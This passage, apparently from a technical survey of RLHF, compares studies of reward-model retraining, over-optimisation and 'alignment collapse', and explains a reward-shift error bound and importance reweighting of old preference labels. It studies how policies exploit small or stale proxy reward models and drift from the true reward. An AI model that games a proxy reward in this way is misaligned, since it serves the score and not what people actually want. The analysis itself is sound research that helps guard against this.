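The simulation shows how much this limit matters. Each response was a list of ten numbers, and the true reward peaked sharply at one such list. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent responses. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. FPO with the true reward kept the policy moving towards the peak, but widening both of the reward model's layers to 256 units largely removed the drift without FPO.

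Keeping more data also helped, but only when the reward model kept training on every response since the start. Standard training with the 32-unit reward model then came close to the peak. Increasing the store of recent responses from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. Collapse in this simulation therefore depended on the reward model being small and no longer training on early responses.

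### Whether the two studies conflict

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces over-optimisation, and Gauthier and colleagues found that it can entrench errors. Their language-model experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

| | Wolf's best design | Gauthier's standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used in each update | All rounds so far | Newest four pairs |
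| Trainable part of the reward model | All 70 or 160 million parameters | Last layer |
| Reward model at each update | Starts again from the same parameters | Continues from the last update |
| Policy at each update | Restarts from the supervised model | Continues from the last update |

Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. Larger reward models and complete data helped in both. The design that failed to recover in Wolf's study was the one most like Gauthier's, in which the policy never restarts. But Wolf's team blame the policy's loss of variety, while Gauthier's blame the reward model's response to the policy's data. The two causes can reinforce each other, because a reward model cannot learn which features people like from labels on nearly identical responses.

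Other results suggest that retraining does not normally cause alignment collapse. In Wolf's experiments, policies were better than in the first round even when the reward model was trained only on the newest labels, provided that the policy restarted. Asghari's system updates the reward model and the policy after every batch without restarting the policy, and it kept improving once the team added the affirmative nudge. No experiment has varied pooling, reward-model size and restarts together on one language model, so their separate effects are unknown.

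### Reward shift and the case for pooling

Pooling does little harm, even though most of the pooled labels concern responses that the current policy no longer gives. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound that helps to show why. *Reward shift* is the extra error that appears when a reward model trained on earlier policies' responses scores those of the current policy. The bound limits the reward model's average error on the current policy's responses to $\sqrt{C}$ times its root-mean-square error on the labelled data, which can come from a mixture of policies. This is the inequality behind the chi-squared penalty, except that $C$ is now the coverage coefficient of the current policy by those data.

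Suppose four rounds contribute equally to the pooled data and the current policy generated the responses in the last one. Every response is then at least a quarter as common in the pooled data as in the policy's output, so $C$ is at most 4 and its square root at most 2. Pooling also provides four times as many labels, which halves the typical error if the reward model can fit them all. In the worst case, the factor of 2 from $\sqrt{C}$ cancels this halving, so the guarantee for the current policy is no weaker than with the newest labels alone. The older labels also keep the reward model accurate on responses that the policy generates again after a restart.

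A reward model that is too small cannot fit all the labels, so its error stops falling as the data grow. Older labels could then make it less accurate on current responses. In Gauthier's simulation, however, the small reward model still did better with the full history of labels.

Tang and colleagues also separate a change in responses from a change in prompts. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of the prompts used later. The bound on the reward error is then 2.6 times as large, even if the policy has not changed. Labelling new responses to the old prompts would not reduce this factor. Testing the policy on more prompts would not reduce it either, because the proxy reward would still supply the scores. The analysis covers a finished policy and gives no rule for how many labels to collect in each round.

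### Reweighting old labels

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can retrain the reward model on the old ones and give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current output. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss for each labelled pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

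where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy that wrote the pair. If both responses have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on new pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new responses or labels.

Reweighting addresses errors that arise when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Such a model can only approximate it, and the best approximation on the starting policy's responses is usually not the best on the current policy's. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would not remove this error. A reward model that could represent the true reward would learn it from unlimited labels with or without reweighting.

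In practice, the team retrain the reward model only after a fixed number of policy updates, because retraining it after every update would take too much compute. They report that the method significantly outperformed standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. They do not claim that it always leads to the best policy.

The main weakness of importance weighting is that a few labels can dominate the loss. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many labels. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them more even but brings back part of the error they were meant to correct.

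In the three-response example, only about four of 1,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses are between A and C. For the policy trained at $\beta=0.25$, those four labels would carry about 30% of the total weight. If people instead labelled 1,000 pairs from the current policy, about 300 would be between A and C.
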